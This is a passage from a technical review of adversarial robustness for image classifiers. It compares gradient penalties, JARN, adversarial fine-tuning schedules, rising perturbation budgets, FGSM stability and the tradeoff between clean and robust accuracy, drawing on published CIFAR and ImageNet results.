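| PGD adversarial training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, overfitted | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

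As expected, PGD is stronger than both FGSM and SPSA on all three Jacobian-penalised networks, and it reduces accuracy to zero with no limit on perturbation size. AutoAttack finds only slightly more errors than PGD. The robustness seems real but small. At λ = 1, the network has lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one and about a third of its robust accuracy.

Gomes's other measurements weaken the idea that small gradients are a sign of masking. The masked network, which was the overfitted FGSM one, had an average input gradient length of 0.40, compared with 0.02 after PGD adversarial training and 0.02 to 0.04 with the Jacobian penalty. Its gradients also seemed to point the wrong way, since the similarity between the directions of its FGSM and PGD perturbations was only 0.07, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.58 to 0.67 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.72 after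 adversarial training. But an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, so a low value can simply mean that the loss is strongly curved.

The study is small and unpolished. Most scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images, so the difference between 4% and 10% may be only 12 images. The text still contains the author's notes about doubtful passages. However, its result for CURE is close to the 33.7% that Croce and Hein measured for CURE's ResNet-18 on the full test set.

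These networks may also not represent the method of Jakubovitz and Giryes well. Their CIFAR-10 network had 89.16% clean accuracy at λ = 0.5, while Gomes's had 71.0% at the same nominal weight. Gomes doesn't report adding the penalty after standard training, so the results may be weak evidence about the effect of adding it late.

### The checks on the ImageNet gradient penalty

The penalised Swin-B's 51.6% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to lower it further. Doubling the steps of every attack except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points. A more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack, with additional attacks and losses, raised it by 0.08 points.

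They also tried a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. If a network's own gradients are misleading, examples from a different network may work better. Here they worked worse. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% on PGD-100 examples made with the adversarially trained Swin-B, compared with 54% on examples made with its own gradients. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the maximum perturbation grew to 32/255.

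The penalised network's loss is mildly flat-then-steep, like the one in the one-dimensional example, since its gradient and curvature grow quickly a short distance from the clean image. This doesn't stop PGD, because PGD computes a new gradient after each step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the 4/255 budget. The average squared error was about 190 times smaller than after standard training, but still more than twice as large as after adversarial training.

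In their CIFAR-10 repeat, the choice of attack made a large difference to measured robustness even without masking. The penalised network scored 46.7% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts but 39.6% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training fell from 48.9% to 42.1%. PGD alone would have ranked the two methods correctly but overstated the robustness of both by about seven points.

### Why JARN failed

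Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients that loosely resemble the input image. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* tests whether training for this resemblance also makes a network robust. Its method, JARN, trains the classifier together with a second network. The second network learns to distinguish the classifier's input gradients from real training images, while the classifier learns to produce gradients that the second network classifies as real images.

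The theoretical case for this is weak. It uses a result that the linearised distance to an error is at most

α + C/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the difference between the top two logits, α measures how well g aligns with the image, and C is a constant. This is an upper limit. Better alignment raises the limit, but the actual distance can stay small.

The original results already suggested that JARN's robustness might not survive stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 67.2% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-5, 27.6% under PGD-10 and 15.5% under PGD-20. It was still falling quickly at 20 steps, where the tests stopped, whereas adversarial training had nearly levelled off, with 47.3% under PGD-10 and 45.9% under PGD-20. Part of JARN's 15.5% may come from the random noise it adds to its training images, since training with such noise alone gave 7.5%.

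The paper used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking. JARN's accuracy was 76.7% on examples made with an adversarially trained network and 17.4% on examples made with another JARN network that had different starting parameters. Both attacks were weaker than a direct attack, which reduced accuracy to 15.5%, so the paper concluded that JARN's robustness did not rely on masking.

That conclusion may be correct, but JARN still isn't robust. Croce and Hein retrained it, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only reduced accuracy to 71.4%, so the gradients were useful to an attacker. The original attack failed mainly because it ran for too few steps. With the same cross-entropy loss, 100 steps of the improved PGD reduced accuracy to 2.1%. A network can pass the checks for gradient masking and still have almost no robustness, because those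 checks only compare attacks with one another.

Another smoothness penalty failed in the same way. In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) penalise changes in the network's output near natural images. The results page for the *AutoAttack* software (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists a network from the paper's first version with a reported robust accuracy of 71.2%, but only 1.35% under AutoAttack. In the later version, Jin and Rinard report robustness comparable to that of existing defences.

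Training a network's gradients to look a certain way can produce some real robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B so that the gradients of its class logits lined up with the edges in the image, without penalising their size. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.8%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieves. But when they aligned the absolute values of the gradients instead, the network met the objective with gradients whose sign flipped rapidly across the image, and it did not become robust.

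### Penalties without a strong test

Croce and Hein's evaluation includes no network trained with a plain input-gradient, Jacobian or cross-Lipschitz penalty, so the MNIST comparison of early and late penalties still depends on DeepFool. If DeepFool overstated robustness more for the late-start networks than for the early-start ones, the late-start networks' small advantage could disappear.

The JARN paper also reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with double backpropagation, an input-gradient penalty, had 0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly higher than after standard training, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair test of the method.

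The only robustness results for CURE on SVHN are from PGD-10. JARN's most striking result is 98.1% on MNIST under PGD-40 at a budget of 0.3, and the version of JARN that adds FGSM training scored 46.7% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. There are no AutoAttack results for any of these three cases.

None of these studies includes an attack designed specifically for networks with a sensitivity penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack makes one unnecessary, because their penalty shrinks only the cross-entropy gradient, while AutoAttack also uses other losses and a gradient-free search. This is reasonable, but Athalye and colleagues broke most of the 2018 defences with attacks tailored to each one.

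## Can fine-tuning on adversarial examples replace adversarial training from scratch?

When the task stays the same, a standard-trained network is usually a good starting point for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning have matched full adversarial training from scratch against PGD attacks. On ImageNet, starting from a standard checkpoint raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points, but hundreds of adversarial epochs still gave better results than 50. Adversarial fine-tuning of a non-robust network on a new task often fails unless the perturbation budget grows gradually.

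### Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training tends to overfit. When Jeddi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy on training images kept rising, but its clean and robust accuracy on test images peaked early and then declined. They suspected this happened because the learning rate stayed constant for too long. To test this, they fine-tuned one standard-trained ResNet-18 with six different schedules, each halving the learning rate at a different interval. The longer a schedule held the rate constant, the higher the robust accuracy on training images and the lower both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

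Their method therefore takes a standard-trained network and runs only ten epochs of PGD training, with a learning-rate schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The learning rate starts low so that the first adversarial updates don't erase what the network has learned about clean images. It then rises smoothly for a few epochs to speed up learning, and drops fast before the network overfits.

The table compares this method with PGD training from scratch. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a PGD-20 attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet, which is half the usual budget for that dataset.

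| Dataset | Training | Network | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | WideResNet-32×10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28×10 | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100 | From scratch | WideResNet-28×10 | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28×10 | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 min |
| ImageNet | From scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
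| ImageNet | Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

On both CIFAR datasets, fine-tuning gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch, in about a tenth of the time. On ImageNet, it took about a ninth of the time and clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher, but robust accuracy was 2 points lower.

Fine-tuning gave better results when the standard training had used more data. Jeddi and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 whose standard training had included about a billion weakly labelled images. It reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and its robust accuracy was 7.5 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 images to the standard training raised robust accuracy by less, from 51.7% to 52.8%. In both cases the adversarial phase used only the original training images. Running PGD on the extra images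 too would have taken far more computation.

### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning?

The 5.9-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from an uneven comparison between two networks of different depths, and Jeddi and colleagues do not say whether they measured the timings on the same hardware. They also used no attack stronger than PGD-20. AutoAttack has typically lowered such scores by two or three points for other adversarially trained networks, so 51.7% is probably too high.

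*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* provides a closer baseline. It trained a WideResNet-28×10, the network that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned, for up to 155 epochs on CIFAR-10. Some runs used PGD examples from the first epoch, while others began with standard training and switched to PGD examples partway through. Early stopping ended a run soon after the first drop in the learning rate, once the loss on clean test images had levelled off. Robust accuracy again means accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

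| Training | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial throughout | 86.8% | 46.8% | 14.7 h |
| Adversarial throughout, stopped early | 87.1% | 47.8% | 10.9 h |
| Standard, then adversarial | 87.9% | 47.9% | 7.8 h |
| Standard, then adversarial, stopped early | 87.9% | 51.9% | 4.1 h |

Early stopping alone adds 1 point of robust accuracy and a first phase of standard training alone adds 1.1, but the two together add 5.1. The combined result nearly matches that of Jeddi and colleagues, although this network never completed its standard training. Much of their gain therefore seems to come from a short adversarial phase that ends soon after the learning rate falls.

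On smaller networks, early stopping alone did about as well as the combination. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially from the start and stopped early reached 41.7%, compared with 40.7% when it began with standard training. For a ResNet-18, the figures were 39.9% and 40.2%. The stopping rule used the clean loss, so it may not have picked the most robust epoch. A better rule might make training from scratch more competitive on the large network too.

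The time saved depends on whether a network with standard training is already available. If it is, fine-tuning takes 486 minutes, 11 times faster than the 5,418 minutes for full adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues list 780 minutes for standard training of the WideResNet-32×10. Including that brings the total to 1,266 minutes, which is only about four times faster. The early-stopped run with a standard first phase is 3.6 times faster than full adversarial training, counting all its epochs. Fine-tuning therefore has little speed advantage over the early-stopped run for anyone who has to train the network from random parameters.

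Faster forms of adversarial training narrow the difference further. In the same comparison, ATTA, which reuses adversarial examples from earlier epochs, reaches 85.7% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy after 134 minutes of training from scratch. If the timings are comparable, ATTA is more than three times as fast as fine-tuning and nearly as robust, but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

### Is a fully trained network a bad place to start?

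*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* also concludes that a fully converged standard network can't serve as the first phase of adversarial training. Switching from clean to adversarial images worked well before the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, but switching later reduced both clean and robust accuracy. The paper's own method switches earlier, as soon as the training loss comes close to its average over the preceding epochs.

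Yet the networks that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned had finished 200 epochs of standard training, with three drops in the learning rate. The learning rate after the switch probably explains the conflict. In the late-switching runs, it had already fallen to a tenth of its initial value or less by the time of the switch, and it never rose again. Those runs also had fewer epochs left. Jeddi and colleagues raised the learning rate again, which let the parameters move away from the standard solution. The analysis of sharpness-aware minimisation by Zhou, Wang and colleagues supports this explanation, since a low enough learning rate can keep the parameters at the old solution after the objective changes.

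In more recent work, a standard-trained network was a useful starting point. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, copied the parameters of a standard-trained ResNet-18 and trained the copy on adversarial examples. They used the original network's temperature-softened predictions as labels instead of the true classes. A second loss term kept the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of each image close together.

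When Zhou and Pei replaced the copied parameters with random ones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.5% to 82.5%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 56.8% to 55.7%. The differences are small, and they report no measure of variation between runs. But the network with random parameters still learned from the standard network through its labels, so the test may understate how much starting from a standard network's parameters would add to ordinary adversarial training.

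Zhou and Pei's explanation is that adversarial training can fail to learn some useful features. Suppose two features identify a class, and 60% of its images show both, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A network that has learned the first feature can always reduce its clean error by learning the second. But attacks can easily manipulate the second feature at first, which also makes the network less reliable on images that show both.

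In their numerical example, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to about 0.2 for the 20% of images that show only that feature. For the 60% that show both features, it lowers the probability from about 0.5 to below 0.3. The average error goes up, so adversarial training doesn't push the network to learn the second feature. A network with standard training has already learned both features and only has to make them harder to attack. The example shows that this can happen, but its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trained network.

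### Pretrained and random starts on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran the cleanest test of how the starting point affects robustness in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They adversarially trained each network for 50 epochs with perturbations of up to 4/255, once from random parameters and once from a network with standard training on ImageNet, using the same simple data augmentation both times. They then added heavy augmentation to the pretrained version and extended its adversarial training to 300 epochs. They measured robustness with AutoAttack.

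| Network | Random start, clean | Random start, robust | Pretrained start, clean | Pretrained start, robust | Pretrained, 300 epochs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 37.1% | 69.4% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 31.7% | 68.0% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 31.8% | 66.8% | 39.1% | 44.0% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. Singh and colleagues also tested each network with a different input stage, made of several small convolutions. Across all six versions, starting from pretrained weights raised clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points.

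Starting from a standard checkpoint also made training more stable. With heavy augmentation, a ConvNeXt that started from random parameters failed to train. From the standard checkpoint, the same augmentation worked and raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% within 50 epochs.

Starting from a pretrained model had a less consistent effect on robustness to attacks outside the training budget. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 rose from 28.9% to 42.4%, but ViT-S's fell slightly, from 35.5% to 34.5%.

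Here the two runs share the architecture, the attack and the number of adversarial epochs, so the starting point explains the difference. The pretrained networks took more total computation because they had also gone through standard training. The result therefore shows how much it helps to start from a checkpoint that already exists, but not that someone with a fixed amount of computation should use part of it for standard training.

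Extending the adversarial phase from 50 to 300 epochs added another 2.0 to 5.7 points of robust accuracy across the six versions, so these results do not show that ten epochs are enough. Singh and colleagues also note that earlier attempts at short fine-tuning had not reached the robustness of full adversarial training. On ImageNet, starting from a standard checkpoint improves a long adversarial run but does not replace it.

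Standard training on more data didn't reliably help either. Singh and colleagues saw no further benefit from starting with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, but Jeddi and colleagues gained 7.5 points from their billion-image network. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that, without adversarial training, ImageNet-21K pretraining made a ViT more robust and a Swin transformer less robust.

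### Adversarial pretraining on web-scale data

The case for starting from scratch looks strongest for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without training on the classes by comparing the image with a short description of each one. TeCoA and FARE make CLIP more robust through a short period of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained ΔCLIP, a CLIP-style model, on adversarial images from the start, using the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B.

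The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The attack budget is 4/255. For TeCoA and FARE, the table shows the more robust of the two versions tested.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-R, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (fine-tuned) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 74.4% | 41.9% |
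| FARE (fine-tuned) | 70.8% | 35.4% | 80.2% | 40.7% |
| ΔCLIP (adversarial from scratch) | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.3% | 81.5% |

ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than TeCoA on ImageNet, with almost the same clean accuracy, even though TeCoA used ImageNet's training images. Its lead on ImageNet-R is much larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset overfits and damages the general knowledge that makes CLIP useful. The loss is especially clear on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify. On clean images from that set, the original CLIP scored 70.8%, ΔCLIP 46.1% and TeCoA 19.8%.

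However, ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned models in more than its starting point. It is a larger network, takes higher-resolution images as input and uses machine-written captions alongside the original ones. Above all, its adversarial training covered a far larger and more varied set of images. Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP on the same web data would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the data, but Wang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

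Most users also lack the computing resources for this method. Ordinary CLIP training already takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much. They reduced the added computation by training first on 112 × 112 pixel images with two PGD steps, then at 224 × 224 with three, and finally at 336 × 336 with four.

They also used adversarial images to train LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. This training failed completely with the ordinary CLIP encoder, but worked with ΔCLIP and made the system more robust. Starting from a non-robust encoder can therefore be a serious obstacle when the network has to learn a new task and robustness at the same time.

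### Why new tasks are harder

Ngnawé and colleagues found the same obstacle in image classification. They adapted six non-robust networks to five smaller datasets, covering aircraft models, car models, bird species, dog breeds and a wide range of objects (Caltech256). They gave each network a new final layer with random parameters, then adversarially trained the network for 50 epochs. The attack was APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

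With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, a ViT reached only 6.4% clean accuracy and 2.8% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset, which has 100 classes. A Swin transformer reached 7.7% clean accuracy on the same dataset, but 80.0% on Caltech256. On all five datasets, both networks lost at least 10 points of clean accuracy compared with standard fine-tuning. Even a budget of 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by as much as 14 points.

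The networks were slow to start learning the new task. In standard fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rose from the first epoch. With adversarial examples at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on the car dataset and past epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

A delay leaves fewer epochs for learning, so it could directly cause the poor result. But a difficult task could also lengthen the delay and, separately, lower the final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

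The training losses give some idea of what goes wrong. During standard fine-tuning on the car dataset, the Swin transformer's loss fell on clean images but rose on attacked ones, so the two goals initially conflicted. With a fixed adversarial budget, both losses stayed high and nearly equal for about 20 epochs. One would expect this from a network that is hard to attack because its output barely depends on its input, and that therefore hasn't learned to classify anything.

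### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to let the network learn the task first. The perturbation budget starts at zero, rises in a straight line from epoch T₁ to epoch T₂, and then stays at its target:

ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁

ε(t) = ε_target · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε_target for t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37 for runs of 50 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is therefore 10/25 of the target, or 1.6/255. They chose both values from measurements on one of the hardest cases, the Swin transformer on the aircraft dataset, and used them everywhere.

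The table shows some of the results at 4/255. The CLIP ConvNeXt is a convolutional network pretrained in the CLIP style on about two billion captioned images.

| Network and dataset | Fixed budget, clean | Fixed budget, robust | Rising budget, clean | Rising budget, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, aircraft | 6.4% | 2.8% | 58.6% | 13.2% |
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
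| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.5% | 40.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| ConvNeXt, dogs | 68.9% | 31.6% | 78.4% | 26.3% |

The rising budget improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. It improved robust accuracy in 21 and lowered it in the other nine, by up to 5.3 points. In each of those nine, the fixed budget had already produced a clean accuracy above 56%, so the network could learn the task without a rising budget. There, the rising budget mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy, perhaps because the network trained at the full budget for only the last 13 epochs.

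At 8/255, the fixed budget failed in most cases. The rising budget gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and higher robust accuracy in nearly all.

Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge the methods by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. By this measure, the rising budget scored higher in every case at both targets. For the ConvNeXt on dog breeds, expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, but accuracy at the full budget fell by 5.3 points. The measure gives clean and lightly altered images as much weight as images altered at full strength. It suits a system that will rarely face a determined attacker, but it can hide a loss of worst-case robustness.

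Favourable tuning is unlikely to explain the improvements, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the fixed budget and reused it for the rising one. The results also changed little under AutoAttack. With the rising budget, the Swin transformer's robust accuracy dropped from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars.

How fast the budget rises matters more than how long it stays at zero. The next table gives results for the Swin transformer on the car dataset at 4/255 for different values of T₁ and T₂.

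| Budget starts rising (T₁) | Budget reaches target (T₂) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 5 (sudden) | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

A sudden jump to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and the network never recovered. A gradual rise between epochs 5 and 25 gave the highest robust accuracy, 5.4 points above the default, but clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Someone who cares most about worst-case robustness should therefore try a faster rise before returning to a fixed budget.

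Jeddi and colleagues also switched suddenly from clean images to full-strength attacks, and their networks did not collapse. However, they started with a very low learning rate, which limits the damage from the first adversarial updates. A small initial budget may do the same, and so may the gradual warm-up that keeps penalty fine-tuning from collapsing.

### When a robust starting network helps

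Another option is to start from a network already adversarially trained on a large dataset. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), such a network reached 57.4% robust accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. An outside test with 100 attack steps and 1,000 random restarts found 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. That was still 7.1 points above the baseline without adversarial pretraining, even though the baseline was tested with a weaker attack.

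Ngnawé and colleagues compared fine-tuning robust and non-robust pretrained networks on new tasks. On the aircraft dataset, an adversarially pretrained Swin transformer reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy when fine-tuned with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255. The non-robust Swin, fine-tuned with a gradually increasing budget, had almost the same clean accuracy (73.8%) but only 32.0% robust accuracy. Gradually increasing the budget for the robust Swin raised clean accuracy to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.9%, so starting from a robust network largely removes the need to increase the budget gradually.

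The type of pretraining can matter more than its robustness. On the car dataset, the non-robust CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.1% robust accuracy with a rising budget, compared with 68.4% for an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt with a fixed budget. On the aircraft dataset, the CLIP network did worse, with 50.7% compared with 62.0%. It was pretrained on far more images, which may have made up for its lack of robustness on cars.

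*A Guide to Robust Generalization* examines these choices on a larger scale, with a benchmark of all 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial losses, three fine-tuning methods and six small datasets. Training used ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 in every case. The final score combined accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack in three norms, and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

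One of the losses was the ordinary cross-entropy on adversarial examples. The other was TRADES, which trains on the clean image x and adds a term that keeps the prediction for its attacked version x′ close to the prediction for x:

L(x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p stands for the predicted class probabilities, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the second term.

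With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best configuration was a large ConvNeXt with standard pretraining, fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over all datasets and types of test. The best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth among 80 configurations. When fine-tuning lasted five epochs, or changed only the final layer, the top three networks were all adversarially pretrained. The best total score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than the best after five. Adversarial pretraining is therefore most useful when long adversarial fine-tuning isn't practical.

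That ranking is consistent with the large advantage of starting from a robust network on the aircraft dataset, because it combines robustness at 4/255 with clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions. Also, only five of the 40 networks were adversarially pretrained, and all five were pretrained on the standard ImageNet dataset, while the top-ranked ConvNeXt was pretrained on a larger one.

The winning network averaged 66%, so it did not collapse in the way Ngnawé and colleagues saw with a fixed budget. TRADES may be part of the reason, because its first term lets the network learn the task on clean images from the first epoch. The benchmark also tuned separate learning rates for the pretrained layers and the new final layer, which could have protected useful features while the final layer was still random.

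### One-step attacks in fine-tuning

Generating the adversarial examples takes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning. Each batch takes 16 passes through the network with seven-step PGD and four with FGSM, so FGSM should be about four times as fast. Its main risk is catastrophic overfitting.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that this risk was much lower when they started from robust networks. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer and a ViT, both adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, on five datasets for 20 to 40 epochs. For each dataset they tried full fine-tuning and three methods that change only a small part of the network.

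For the Swin transformer, using FGSM instead of seven-step PGD reduced robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, average training time fell from 792 minutes to 195 on one GPU. These scores are under PGD-10 and come from the most robust epoch of each run, but results under AutoAttack were similar, with an average difference between FGSM and PGD of at most 0.5 points on the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi used it.

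Using a faster attack saves much more time than training fewer parameters. On Caltech256, fine-tuning the whole Swin transformer with PGD took 810 minutes, and training only the final layer took 719, because every attack step still had to pass through the full network. Fine-tuning the whole transformer with FGSM, a faster attack, took 231 minutes.

Fine-tuning fewer parameters made FGSM more stable. With full fine-tuning, catastrophic overfitting began at a perturbation budget of 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM's best robust accuracy was 10 points below PGD's. When only the final layer was trained, FGSM remained stable up to 32/255. The GradAlign penalty did not improve robustness at 8/255 and increased the average training time by 51%.

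FGSM may be less safe for a network without adversarial pretraining. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. FGSM training also collapsed after about 43 epochs in the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose main runs began from a standard checkpoint. Zhao and Bagchi's runs from a robust start were stable, but all their runs ended by epoch 40, so the stability could come from the robust start, the shorter training or both. Anyone who fine-tunes a standard-trained network with FGSM should test the network regularly with PGD during training and keep the last checkpoint from before any collapse.

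## How much clean accuracy is lost, and can the loss be limited?

A robust network's clean accuracy loss is how far its clean accuracy falls below that of a standard-trained network with the same architecture. In the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this loss was 6.4 points for the gradient penalty and 7.0 for adversarial training. Comparing only the two robust networks would show the penalty's 0.6-point advantage but not the larger loss from both methods.

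### The cost across published networks

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with the published accuracy of standard networks to measure how much was lost. He found a standard network with the same architecture for 90 of them, used a related architecture for 94, and found no match for the other two.

| Dataset and perturbation budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean cost | Mean clean cost, exact matches only |
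|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in's accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly the figure he gives for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average over exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten networks.

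Other choices make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the ℓ∞ tests were trained on extra data, which the matching standard networks generally did not use. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the standard accuracies from the original training recipes, although newer recipes give better results.

The loss in clean accuracy also varies widely between networks, from 0.1 to 15.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget. Only two robust networks in the whole survey had higher clean accuracy than their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

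### Why robustness and clean accuracy compete

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Each input consists of one strong feature and many weak ones, and its label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so on its own it gives almost no information about the label.

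Together, however, the weak features are very informative. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Standard training favours this average over the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, shifting all the weak features against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, but it loses about 5 points of clean accuracy.

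Combining the features differently doesn't avoid the conflict. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks like an unaltered input from the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If it is 99% accurate on clean inputs, and 5% of those inputs have a misleading strong feature, it errs on at most a fifth of that 5%. It can then be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

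More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from how the features are distributed. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy with the full datasets but could raise it when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST.

### Is the conflict unavoidable?

The two classes in the example overlap, since any value of a weak feature can come from either class. But in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image classes are well separated. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN it was 0.094, about three times the budget, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

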